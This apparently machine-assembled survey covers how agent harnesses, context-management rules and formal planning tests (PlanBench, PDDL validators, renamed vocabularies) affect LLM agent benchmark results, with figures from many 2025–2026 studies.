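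Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. With GPT-5.6 Sol on Harness-Bench, a task cost $0.95 in Nanobot and $0.32 in OpenClaw, but Nanobot earned full credit on 24.8% of the tasks and OpenClaw on 31.0%. The best harness can also depend on whether partly completed tasks are useful. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Code had the highest mean score, while OpenClaw completed more tasks in full at about 60% of the cost.

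### A standard harness, whole products or disclosure

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends comparing models with a standard harness, such as mini-SWE-agent. It reports that changing the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Customizing the harness for each model makes comparisons difficult and risks tuning the harness to the test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also uses standard harnesses to compare models.

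A standard harness may suit some models better than others. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another. A shared harness may also do part of the work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) identifies whether the model or the harness makes each important decision, such as whether to retry after an error, fetch the next page of results or submit the work. If the harness makes those decisions, the score measures the model and harness together, even when the grading is sound.

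Vats and Golev propose comparing pairs of model and harness, and reporting each pair's tokens and delays along with its pass rate. This suits a buyer, who will use the whole product. But the results can become outdated quickly, because popular harnesses get more than two new versions a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts that separating the model from the harness is artificial in deployment, where people use them together, but argues that anyone who presents a ranking of models still has to isolate what the model contributes. Tests of products and tests of models are both useful, and the confusion comes from treating a product's result as a result for its model.

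Better models may also make the harness less important. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores had scores that varied less between harnesses. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of their three harnesses. Starace predicted the same pattern on GAIA, but Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models tested, gained the most from structured harnesses on the harder tasks. Better models may do well in any competent harness on familiar coding work, but not on every kind of task.

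*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends that testers publish a harness card, whichever design they choose. The card covers seven areas: execution limits, tools, context, scheduling and retries, logs, verification, and permissions. The card for the full harness in the grid lists a limit of 50 steps, a context of at most 32,000 tokens, and three attempts after a failed tool call. Readers can tell from the cards that two scores came from different conditions, but they need a grid to see how much those conditions changed the scores. Liu and Han add that any reported difference between harnesses should appear next to a rerun of the same agent.

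### What benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that used different harnesses and gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older tests without agents, such as MMLU. They scored how fully each paper described the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the kinds of failure, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and averaged the scores that applied. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. Leaving out the harness score would lower the agent papers' average slightly, to 0.36, so that category does not explain the gap.

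None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, and none got full marks for describing its harness. Seven got half marks. The original SWE-bench paper got zero, but it tested models without an agent harness, so the category arguably did not apply. AgentBench had the highest overall score, 0.70, partly because it counted each kind of failure in every environment.

The averages are rough because one person scored every paper in a single pass, two of them from only the abstract and the project's web page. The standard for full marks on the harness was also strict. A paper had to give the tools, the prompts, the stopping rule and a digest, which is a code computed from the exact contents of the software environment. Many projects give only a name or version label, which the maintainers can later attach to different software. OSWorld's instructions include no digest, so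 someone who follows them a year later may unknowingly run the same tasks in a different environment.

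## Testing how agents manage a growing context

The full harness in the three-model grid changed context management, retries and checks together, so the grid can't show how much of the gain came from context management. Testers can measure that contribution by changing only the rules for what the model sees at each step, which matter most in long runs.

### Why long runs get harder

An agent's history grows with every step because the harness adds each tool call and its result. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step of SWE-agent, a harness for software work. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the context holds 200,000 tokens after 100 steps. The model processes the whole history again at every step, for a total of about 10 million tokens over the run.

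GPT-5.6 Sol accepts 1.05 million tokens of context, more than the length of *War and Peace*, but models often become less reliable as the context grows, an effect called context rot. A model may overlook or miscopy a number or an instruction that is still in its context. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems therefore shorten the context well before the window is full. Long contexts are also expensive. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generating a token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one, depending on the model.

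### Ways to shorten the context

The simplest method is to drop old tool results. The harness replaces any result older than a set number of steps with a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity", and keeps the model's reasoning and tool calls. The agent loses any detail it never mentioned in its reasoning. If it needs the detail later, it has to repeat the call, but it may guess instead.

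In summarizing, also called compaction, a model condenses the whole history once it reaches a set length. The harness then continues with the original instruction and the summary, and many harnesses also keep the last few steps in full. The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, and the summary can also present a guess as a fact. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect such errors from the shortened context alone.

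An agent can also write notes to a file or a memory store. When the harness clears the context, the notes survive, but the agent loses anything it didn't write down. Notes can go out of date too, so an agent may act on a seat count that was correct 50 steps earlier but has since changed.

If the harness stores the full history outside the context, the agent can search it and retrieve what it needs. Belcak and colleagues show why this can be necessary, using the example of a tool that reports coin tosses. A summary of limited length can't record an unlimited number of tosses, so an agent that has only the summary and must later name the result of any given toss will eventually fail. An agent with a searchable record can look up the result, but it has to realize that something is missing before it will search. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes ACM, a system that trains agents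 to fetch discarded content.

Finally, the agent can hand part of the work to a sub-agent, which has its own context and returns only its result. Because the sub-agent receives only what the main agent passes on, it may break a rule it was never given. It may also return a wrong answer, which the main agent can't check without seeing the evidence behind it.

### How a summary can lose a constraint

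Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and an employee asks an agent to move its 60 passengers to the earliest flights with free seats. After the tenth passenger, the employee adds that people on the same reservation must stay together. After the 35th, the harness replaces the history with this summary:

> Passengers 1 to 35 are rebooked. Next is passenger 36. The 8:00 flight has one free seat and the 11:00 flight has twelve.

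The harness still supplies the original request, but the employee's later message is gone. Passengers 36 and 37 share a reservation and should both be on the 11:00 flight, but the agent puts one of them on the 8:00 flight instead. Every tool call is valid, and the agent reports that it has rebooked all 60 passengers. A grader that compares the final records marks the trial as failed.

The first wrong booking comes after the summary that caused it, so a reviewer who looks only for faulty tool calls would miss the cause. Dropping old tool results would have avoided this failure, because the employee's message was not a tool result.

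### Letting the environment grow

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests the effect of a growing context by keeping the instruction fixed and giving the agent more material to search. It has 15 tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. A program generates the courses, announcements and emails. The size of each environment is the number of tokens in all the tool results that an agent would need to read. Each task has five versions at each of seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

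Success rates fell steeply as the environments grew. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 96.0% at the smallest size to 14.7% at the largest, GPT-5.2 from 72.0% to 21.3%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 64.0% to 17.3%. Claude's context window held 200,000 tokens, so the harness had to cut older material in the largest environments. Gemini's held about a million, so a lack of context space is unlikely to explain its decline.

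The transcripts contain errors that Zeng and colleagues rarely saw in short runs. One agent read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Another looked at the first 100 products in a shop with more than 200, found no match and stopped. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most models stopped making more tool calls as the environment grew, so they were reading a smaller share of it.

In this design, a larger environment lengthens the context but can also add records to handle, each with its own chance of an error. The pass rate could therefore fall even if the longer context had no effect on the model. A cleaner test would keep the number of relevant records fixed and add only irrelevant material.

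### Changing only the context rule

Zeng and colleagues also kept the environments at 128,000 tokens and changed how the harness managed the context. The table shows the percentage of trials that passed.

| Context rule | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clear old tool calls and results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Clear old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
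| Summarize the history | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Tell the model how much space is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Provide a memory for notes | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Let the model call tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Calling tools from code was the only change that clearly helped all three models. A program can go through every page of a product list and return only the matches, so the full list never enters the context. The agents on E-Bench also improved when they could write programs. Calling tools from code changes how the agent works as well as how much it reads, so the gain doesn't come from context management alone.

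Most of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 75 trials on variants of only 15 tasks. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, the harness cleared or summarized the history only after 200,000 tokens, but their unmodified runs averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens, so many trials probably ended before the rule took effect.

Sub-agents did not help in this test. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 34.0% of the trials in the basic harness and 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent harness, which offers sub-agents and summaries. In some trials, the main agent started many sub-agents to gather quiz details but didn't give them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself with less space left in its context, and it made up some of the details.

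Lindenbauer and colleagues compared two ways of shortening an agent's context on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One kept tool results from only the last ten steps. The other summarized 21 steps at a time and kept the last ten in full. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agent solved 53.4% of the tasks with its full history, 54.8% with old results dropped and 53.8% with summaries. Dropping old results cut the cost per task from $1.29 to $0.61, and summarizing cut it to $0.64.

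In four of the five model setups, neither rule changed the pass rate significantly. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on. Its pass rate fell from 40.4% to 36.4% when old results were dropped and to 31.4% with summaries. But with reasoning off, the same model scored about three points higher under both rules than with its full history.

Summaries also made agents using Qwen3-Coder take 15% more steps than they did with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can hide signs that the agent is stuck and should stop.

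A rule may need different settings in different harnesses. Keeping the last ten steps of tool results worked well in SWE-agent but badly in OpenHands, where the researchers had to keep more steps to perform as well as summarizing. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, which use up some of the ten steps. If they had kept ten steps in both harnesses, dropping old results would have looked worse than it is.

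### Two studies that disagree about summaries

Two studies from November 2026 seem to disagree about summaries. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found large losses, while Belcak and colleagues found almost none.

Chen and colleagues selected 200 search, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of 12 models then summarized the history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from the summary. Only the summarizing model varied. The agent completed 68.5% of the tasks with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best of the models, and 56.7% on average across all 12.

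Belcak and colleagues compared agents that kept their full history with agents that summarized it whenever it reached a limit. On six benchmarks of long tasks, with limits between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens, summarizing changed the pass rate by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of these changes are weak evidence about the effect of summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol got its best result on SWE-bench Verified, 88.8% compared with 84.4% for the full history, with a 36,000-token limit. But half of its full-history runs never exceeded 18,000 tokens, so most runs probably needed no summary. A stricter test replaced the history after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 82.4% on SWE-bench Verified (2.0 points below its full-history score) and 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (3.3 points below). Claude Opus 4.5 matched its full-history score on SWE-bench Verified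 and improved by 4.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

The studies differ partly because Belcak and colleagues let an agent redo lost work and still pass, while Chen and colleagues limited how much it could redo. After the summary, Chen and colleagues' agent could take only as many actions as the original run had needed to finish. More than 90% of the failed runs reached this limit. If the original run was of typical length, about half of new runs with the full history would also have needed more actions than the limit allowed. The limit may therefore explain much of the loss, although it doesn't affect comparisons between summarizing models.

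The kind of task matters too. In Chen and colleagues' coding tasks, the agent's edits remained in the project's files, and an agent that continued from those files with no history or summary solved 58% to 72% of the tasks. Search agents had no similar record of earlier work. Without a summary, their success rate was 26.9% when the original run had stopped a quarter of the way through and 7.4% when it had stopped three quarters of the way through. Summaries raised these rates to 52.9% and 34.6%. Good results on coding benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that an agent can keep track of facts that exist only in its context.

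A summary sometimes helps an agent more than its full history does. In one search task, the agent had gone through 145 rounds without finding a promising answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary highlighted two relevant search results that the agent had never followed up. An agent continuing from that summary confirmed the answer in three actions, while the original run had needed another 49.

### Million-token inputs

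Belcak and colleagues also ran a test with questions about long documents. In one version, the model received the whole input at once. In the other, the harness saved the input as files, and the agent read parts of them with command-line tools. The longest inputs had about two million words.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better with files on all seven benchmarks, by 1.0 to 30.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5's results ranged from 0.4 points worse to 40.0 points better, but some inputs were too long for its 200,000-token window, which may account for part of its gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's window is about five times larger, so its results are stronger evidence that fitting the input into the window is not enough. The longest inputs exceeded that window too, though. Command-line tools can count and search exactly, so a shorter context may not be the only reason for the improvement.

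### Facts spread over a conversation

Models can also lose track of information in short conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split 600 instructions into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. As a control, it also gave models all the pieces at once in a list. Across 15 models, scores were about 5% lower with the list than with the original instruction, and 39% lower on average when the pieces were revealed gradually.

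Most of the decline came from inconsistency. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, proposed an answer too early and kept relying on that answer after the user had supplied the correct information.

Repeating the facts recovered only part of the lost performance. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with the list and 59.1% in the gradual conversation. When the user restated everything in a final turn, the score rose to 76.6%. The model then had the same facts as in the list, but the context also contained its earlier wrong attempts. This suggests that a harness should sometimes remove old material even when there is room for it.

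The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so current models may do better. The test also doesn't cover storage between sessions. A test of that would have a user reveal facts in one session and ask for them in a later one, where the agent starts with an empty context and has only its stored notes.

### Searching a fixed collection

When an agent searches the live web, pages can change between trials, and testers may not know which pages contain the evidence. A fixed collection of documents solves both problems if testers label the relevant ones. Belcak and colleagues used a fixed copy of Wikipedia for FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each require information from 2 to 15 articles. They graded only the final answer, but this design would also let testers score the search separately.

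Let $F$ mean that the agent found all the necessary articles. Its chance of a correct answer is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(F)\,P(\text{correct}\mid F) + P(\text{not }F)\,P(\text{correct}\mid \text{not }F).$$

Suppose an agent finds all the articles it needs for 60% of the questions, answers 90% of those correctly and guesses correctly on 10% of the rest. Its score is 58%. If it answered correctly every time it found the articles, the score would rise only to 64%, so most of the possible improvement would have to come from better search. The questions with easily found articles may also be easier to answer, so testers should check the 90% figure by giving the agent the right articles.

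An agent can find the answer and still not use it. In Chen and colleagues' search tasks, 8% of the summaries contained the correct answer. The agent succeeded in only 60% of the cases with such a summary, compared with 42% of the others.

### Measuring what stays in the context

A final score doesn't show which facts an agent lost. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a measure called context retention, the share of task-relevant files, tests and constraints that are in the context at each step. If $R_t$ is the set of relevant items at step $t$, and $c_t$ is the context, it can be written as

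$$\text{retention}_t = \frac{\text{number of items in } R_t \text{ that appear in } c_t}{\text{number of items in } R_t}.$$

The paper proposes this measure but does not calculate it for its own grid. Someone has to decide which items are relevant, and the list changes as the agent learns more. The measure also gives every item equal weight. In the rebooking example, a summary that kept nine of ten relevant facts would have 90% retention, even if the missing fact was the rule about shared reservations.

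Chen and colleagues measured something close to context retention, but only when the context was summarized. A language model listed the information needed to finish each task, an average of 27.9 items, and checked each summary against the list. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. A simple check for whether an item appears in the context could miss the distortions.

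Among failed runs, those whose summaries had left out an important fact repeated completed work 18.2 percentage points more often. Premature conclusions, where a summary presented an open question as settled, appeared in 56.7% of the runs that ended early and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. Because these comparisons leave out successful runs, they can't show how much each error raises the risk of failure.

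*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* also proposes a recovery rate, the chance that an agent returns to useful work within $k$ steps of a detected problem, such as a tool error. The paper does not calculate this rate either. It would miss the rebooking failure, because losing the employee's message triggered no error. To measure recovery from a lost fact, testers could remove a known fact and record whether the agent looks it up again before acting. They would also need to check whether the agent then finishes the task. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents tried to recover missing information in 95.1% of the failed runs where this applied, but often used up their remaining actions doing so.

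## Testing planning with problems that a program can check

An agent that splits up passengers on the same reservation may have lost the rule against doing so from its context, or it may have had the rule and planned badly. Formal planning tests help separate these causes because the model usually gets everything it needs in one prompt. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In its simplest form, called classical planning, the starting state is fully known, the result of every action is certain, and nothing changes unless the planner acts.

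### Preconditions and effects

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the available actions, and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A state is the set of facts that are true. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$, which must be true before it can happen. Its effects make some facts true, $\text{add}(a)$, and others false, $\text{del}(a)$. The action is possible in state $s$ only if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the state

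$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. This is the action of picking up a block, where `?x` stands for any block:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (handempty))))
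```

A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. The other actions are putting a held block on the table, stacking it on a clear block, and unstacking a clear block from the one below.

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. This plan works:

| Step | Action | Why it is possible | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
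| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear, and the hand is empty | The hand holds C, and A and B are clear |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table and clear |
| 3 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A, and B is clear | A is on B |

If step 2 is left out, the plan fails. A plan validator, a program that checks plans, starts from the initial state and carries out the first action, so the hand holds C. It then checks the preconditions for picking up A. A is on the table and clear, but the validator stops because the hand isn't empty. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a planning system with a validator of this kind, lists what such a program reports: the number of the failing action, the missing facts and the goals not yet met. Here the failing action is the second in the shortened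 plan, the missing fact is that the hand is empty, and the unmet goal is A on B. If a plan ended after putting down C, both its actions would be possible, but it would fail because A never gets onto B.

The validator accepts any plan that works, because it doesn't compare plans with a stored answer. It also rejects a plan that reaches the goal through a forbidden step, which a grader that checks only the final state would accept.

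### PlanBench

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, turned problems of this kind into a benchmark for language models. It covers Blocksworld and Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages. A program generates each problem, describes it in English and converts the model's reply back into a form that a validator can check. A later version of the paper gives these Blocksworld results for GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT-3:

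| Ability | What the model has to do | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a plan | Reach the goal by any valid plan | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Minimizing cost | Reach the goal by a cheapest plan | 33.0% | 5.8% |
| Checking a plan | Judge whether it works, and if not, name what goes wrong | 58.6% | 12.0% |
| Predicting results | Give the state after a series of actions | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Repairing a plan | Plan again after an unexpected change | 48.1% | 6.6% |
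| Reusing a plan | Solve a problem with the first part of a plan in the prompt | 65.3% | 17.0% |
| Generalizing | Extend the pattern in some example plans | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Recognizing a restated goal | Solve an example problem again with its goal reworded (three versions) | 58.0–87.0% | 60.5–77.8% |

InstructGPT-3 could rarely make a plan, but it did well when the goal from an example was restated. In one version of that task, only the order of the goal's parts changes, so the model can copy the example's plan.

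PlanBench tests whether familiar words help language models plan by including versions of its problems in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of objects, actions and facts. For example, "Stack A on B" might become "k7 x4 x9". The renaming doesn't affect an ordinary planning program, because the structure of the problem is the same, but the language models of the time failed almost completely on the renamed problems.

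Other early results were also discouraging. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that prompts for step-by-step reasoning helped in Blocksworld only when researchers tailored them narrowly to the problem. Models made their plans worse by criticizing them, but feedback from a reliable external checker improved the plans. OpenAI's first reasoning models, from 2024, did much better but remained unreliable on large or renamed problems.

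### Where reasoning models stand

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems than PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. Its 360 newly generated problems covered eight domains, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. Three classical planners had 30 minutes for each of the same problems. Because renaming doesn't affect these planners, the table gives their results only once.

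| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best classical planner depends on the mix of domains. It solved 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in two domains with repetitive plans, which involve making sandwiches and tightening nuts. It solved 31 fewer in the domains with planetary rovers, elevators and box-pushing puzzles. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems, eight more than Gemini. The planners also run on a single processor core, often for seconds, while the models need large clusters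 of graphics chips. Still, matching competition-winning planners is a very different result from GPT-4's 34.3% on problems with five blocks.

PlanBench has become too easy for some models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report that Gemini-3-flash solved 97% to 99% of the problems in four of its domains, two of them with renamed vocabulary. GPT-5.4 averaged only 28% on the same domains, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, which suggests that the models' settings or the grading affected the scores. An LLM judge graded the plans instead of a validator, and GPT-5.4's scores varied by 6 to 10 points when the judge graded the same plans three times.

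### What meaningful names contribute

A problem can be hard because it needs a long plan or because its vocabulary is confusing. In October, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) studied the two causes separately in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They measured structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, and found that a classical formula could estimate this length well without solving the problem. The formula ignores everything that actions make false. In the three-block example, the hand would still count as empty after it lifted C, so A would reach B in three steps instead of four. Such estimates put problems in nearly the right order of difficulty, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 across three domains (1 would be a perfect match).

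To isolate the effect of vocabulary, Debnath and colleagues gave the model Qwen 2.5-72B five versions of the same 40 Blocksworld problems. They kept the ordinary names of actions and facts in one version and replaced increasing shares of them with meaningless tokens in the others, which left the length of the shortest plans unchanged. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with ordinary names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all of them. It always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions when names were replaced.

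The researchers had to use the same problems each time to detect the effect of renaming. When they tested the same model on two separate sets, it solved 30% of the problems with ordinary names and 35% of the renamed ones. The experiment involved only 40 problems and one older model, so the size of the drop is uncertain and may not apply to newer models. Corrêa and colleagues' results suggest that the effect shrinks as models improve. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer.

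Names chosen to mislead make models fail far more often than random names do. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. They used a conventional solver to confirm that each renamed problem was still solvable. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. DeepSeek-R1 solved 83% of these problems with the original names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the invented names. The figures for o4-mini were 93%, 57% and 16%.

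DeepSeek-R1 could usually translate the misleading names when Obadinma and Zhu asked it to. It then solved most of the translated problems in a simple navigation task. It therefore had enough information to plan, but didn't reliably translate the names while planning. Both models date from 2025, and the names came from a search for weaknesses, so these results are weak evidence of how often current models fail on ordinary problems.

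Meaningful names don't always help. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to write Python programs that solve any problem in a domain. Some of the programs worked better when the model had seen only meaningless symbols in place of names.

### Two abilities behind one score

ACPBench-Hard breaks planning into eight tasks, each with 130 open-ended questions from 13 domains. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the scores reflect one planning ability or several, using 11 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, reasoned step by step, or worked in a harness that let them keep notes in files.

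The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from patterns of right and wrong answers. Each combination of a model and a way of answering counts as one test taker. If there is only one ability, test taker $i$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

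where $\theta_i$ is the ability and $b_j$ the difficulty. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. If a question needs two abilities at once, the probabilities multiply:

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_{i1}-b_{j1})\,\sigma(\theta_{i2}-b_{j2}).$$

If the chances of meeting two demands multiply, a model with a 90% chance of meeting one and a 20% chance of meeting the other answers correctly only 18% of the time. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. The multiplying version with two abilities fitted best after a penalty for complexity, but it predicted only slightly more of the answers held back for testing than a version with a single ability (86.1% compared with 84.7%).

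Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning, which concerns single steps, and structural enumeration, which means working out what is possible anywhere in the problem. The table shows which ability each task mainly depends on and, where they report it, the average share of open-ended answers that were correct.

| Task | Example in Blocksworld | Main ability | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
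| Progression | Which facts change if the hand picks up A? | Operational | 46.0% |
| Validation | Which step of this plan is the first impossible one? | Operational | 45.5% |
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? | Operational, with some enumeration | 15.5% |
| Reachability | Name a fact that can never become true | Enumeration | 29.1% |
| Landmarks | Name a fact that must become true in every plan | Enumeration | 24.5% |
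| Action reachability | Name an action that can never become possible | Enumeration | 2.9% |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Some of both | |
| Justification | Which steps of this plan are unnecessary? | Little of either | |

Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but hardly changed structural enumeration. A single planning score can therefore rise without any improvement in structural enumeration, and two models with the same average may fail on different problems. Scores also depend on the question format. With step-by-step reasoning, models got 63% of the yes-or-no questions about action reachability right, where guessing would get about half right, but only 2.8% when they had to produce an answer.

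In a further test, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of the reachability questions correctly by reasoning and 70.0% when given a complete list of what was reachable. It scored only 35.4% when it had to write a program to produce the list. This suggests that the model could use such a list but often couldn't create one. The results on landmark questions fit the theory less well, because the list didn't help but a general-purpose memory raised the score from 53.8% to 65.4%. The division into two abilities is a useful summary of these models' results, but nobody has shown that it holds for the strongest models, which Huang and colleagues did not test.

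### Whether models plan or recall patterns

Subbarao Kambhampati, one of PlanBench's creators, and his colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan but can help with planning. They said a model produces something that resembles plans in its training data, without reliably checking that each step is possible. They proposed a system called LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests a plan and a validator checks it. If the plan fails, the model tries again using the validator's error report. Every plan this system outputs is valid, though the model may never find one. Corrêa and colleagues think the newest results overturn the claim that models can't plan.

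Gemini 3.1 Pro can't have succeeded just by recalling solutions, because the problems were new and some plans ran to hundreds of steps. It could still have recalled a strategy. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which is a well-known method. In its visible reasoning, it also identified four of the eight domains despite the random names. Recognizing domains was probably not the main reason for its success, though, because renaming didn't hurt more in the four domains it never identified. In those domains it solved 141 problems with ordinary names and 134 with random ones, a loss of 5%. In the domains it recognized, it went from 104 to 97, a loss of 7%.

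This is good evidence that recall is not the main explanation, although a model may recognize a domain without mentioning it. Randomly generated domains would be a stronger test, because a model may have no familiar strategy for them. *Reasoning Core* (2025) describes a program that generates such domains and problems in them.

The evidence supports using a validator more strongly than it supports the claim that models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a validator would struggle to tell which plans work. A validator also makes repeated attempts useful, because it can identify the one that succeeded. With the invented names, three rounds of attempts with error reports raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate in Blocksworld from 33% to 76%. The same procedure raised o4-mini's success rate only from 40% to 44%, so the benefit depends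 on how well the model uses the reports.

A model can instead write the PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. La Malfa and colleagues' system did this with GPT-5.4 and solved 90% to 100% of the problems in each PlanBench domain, as scored by the same LLM judge. The planner made almost no difference for Gemini-3-flash, which was already near 97%. On hard box-pushing puzzles, using the planner reduced Gemini-2.5-flash's success from 78% to 20%. The model can make further mistakes when it writes the formal description, and a validator can only check a plan against the description it was given. Misleading names can also disrupt this step. When DeepSeek-R1 had to translate the key-and-door problems into code for a solver, its success fell from 98% to 3%.

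### What these problems leave out

Most of these tests state every relevant fact at the start, but a customer-service agent has to find out which ticket the customer holds before it can tell which actions are possible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues studied part of this difference with 50 problems described in English, each with a hidden PDDL version. In one condition, the model read the whole description and wrote a plan. In the other, an agent used tools to inspect the situation and act, and one impossible action ended the trial.

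The best result on solvable problems was 78% when models wrote out a plan and 40% when they acted as agents. An agent could have retrieved the full description, planned in advance and carried out the plan, so the tools did not make the problems harder. Most agents acted without checking the current state, and most of their failed trials ended when they attempted an impossible action. In both conditions, the models recognized fewer than 10% of the unsolvable problems as unsolvable. At least one of the four models was old and small (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite), so newer models may do better.

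Even in this test, the tools always worked and returned correct information. A real booking tool may time out after making a change, and the agent must then work out whether to try again. A customer may also change the goal partway through, for example by asking for Thursday instead. PlanBench's repair task includes an unexpected change, but the prompt describes exactly what happened. An agent in use may have to notice the change by itself, and it may be unable to undo some earlier actions, such as canceling the old flight.

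## Testing plans and single decisions within a run

When an agent fails to change a flight, the final database shows only that the reservation is wrong. The agent may have planned badly, for example by omitting a step to check whether the ticket allows changes. It may have planned well but called the cancellation tool by mistake, or called the right tool with the wrong date. Or the plan and the tool call may both have been right, but the booking system timed out. Each of these failures needs a different fix.

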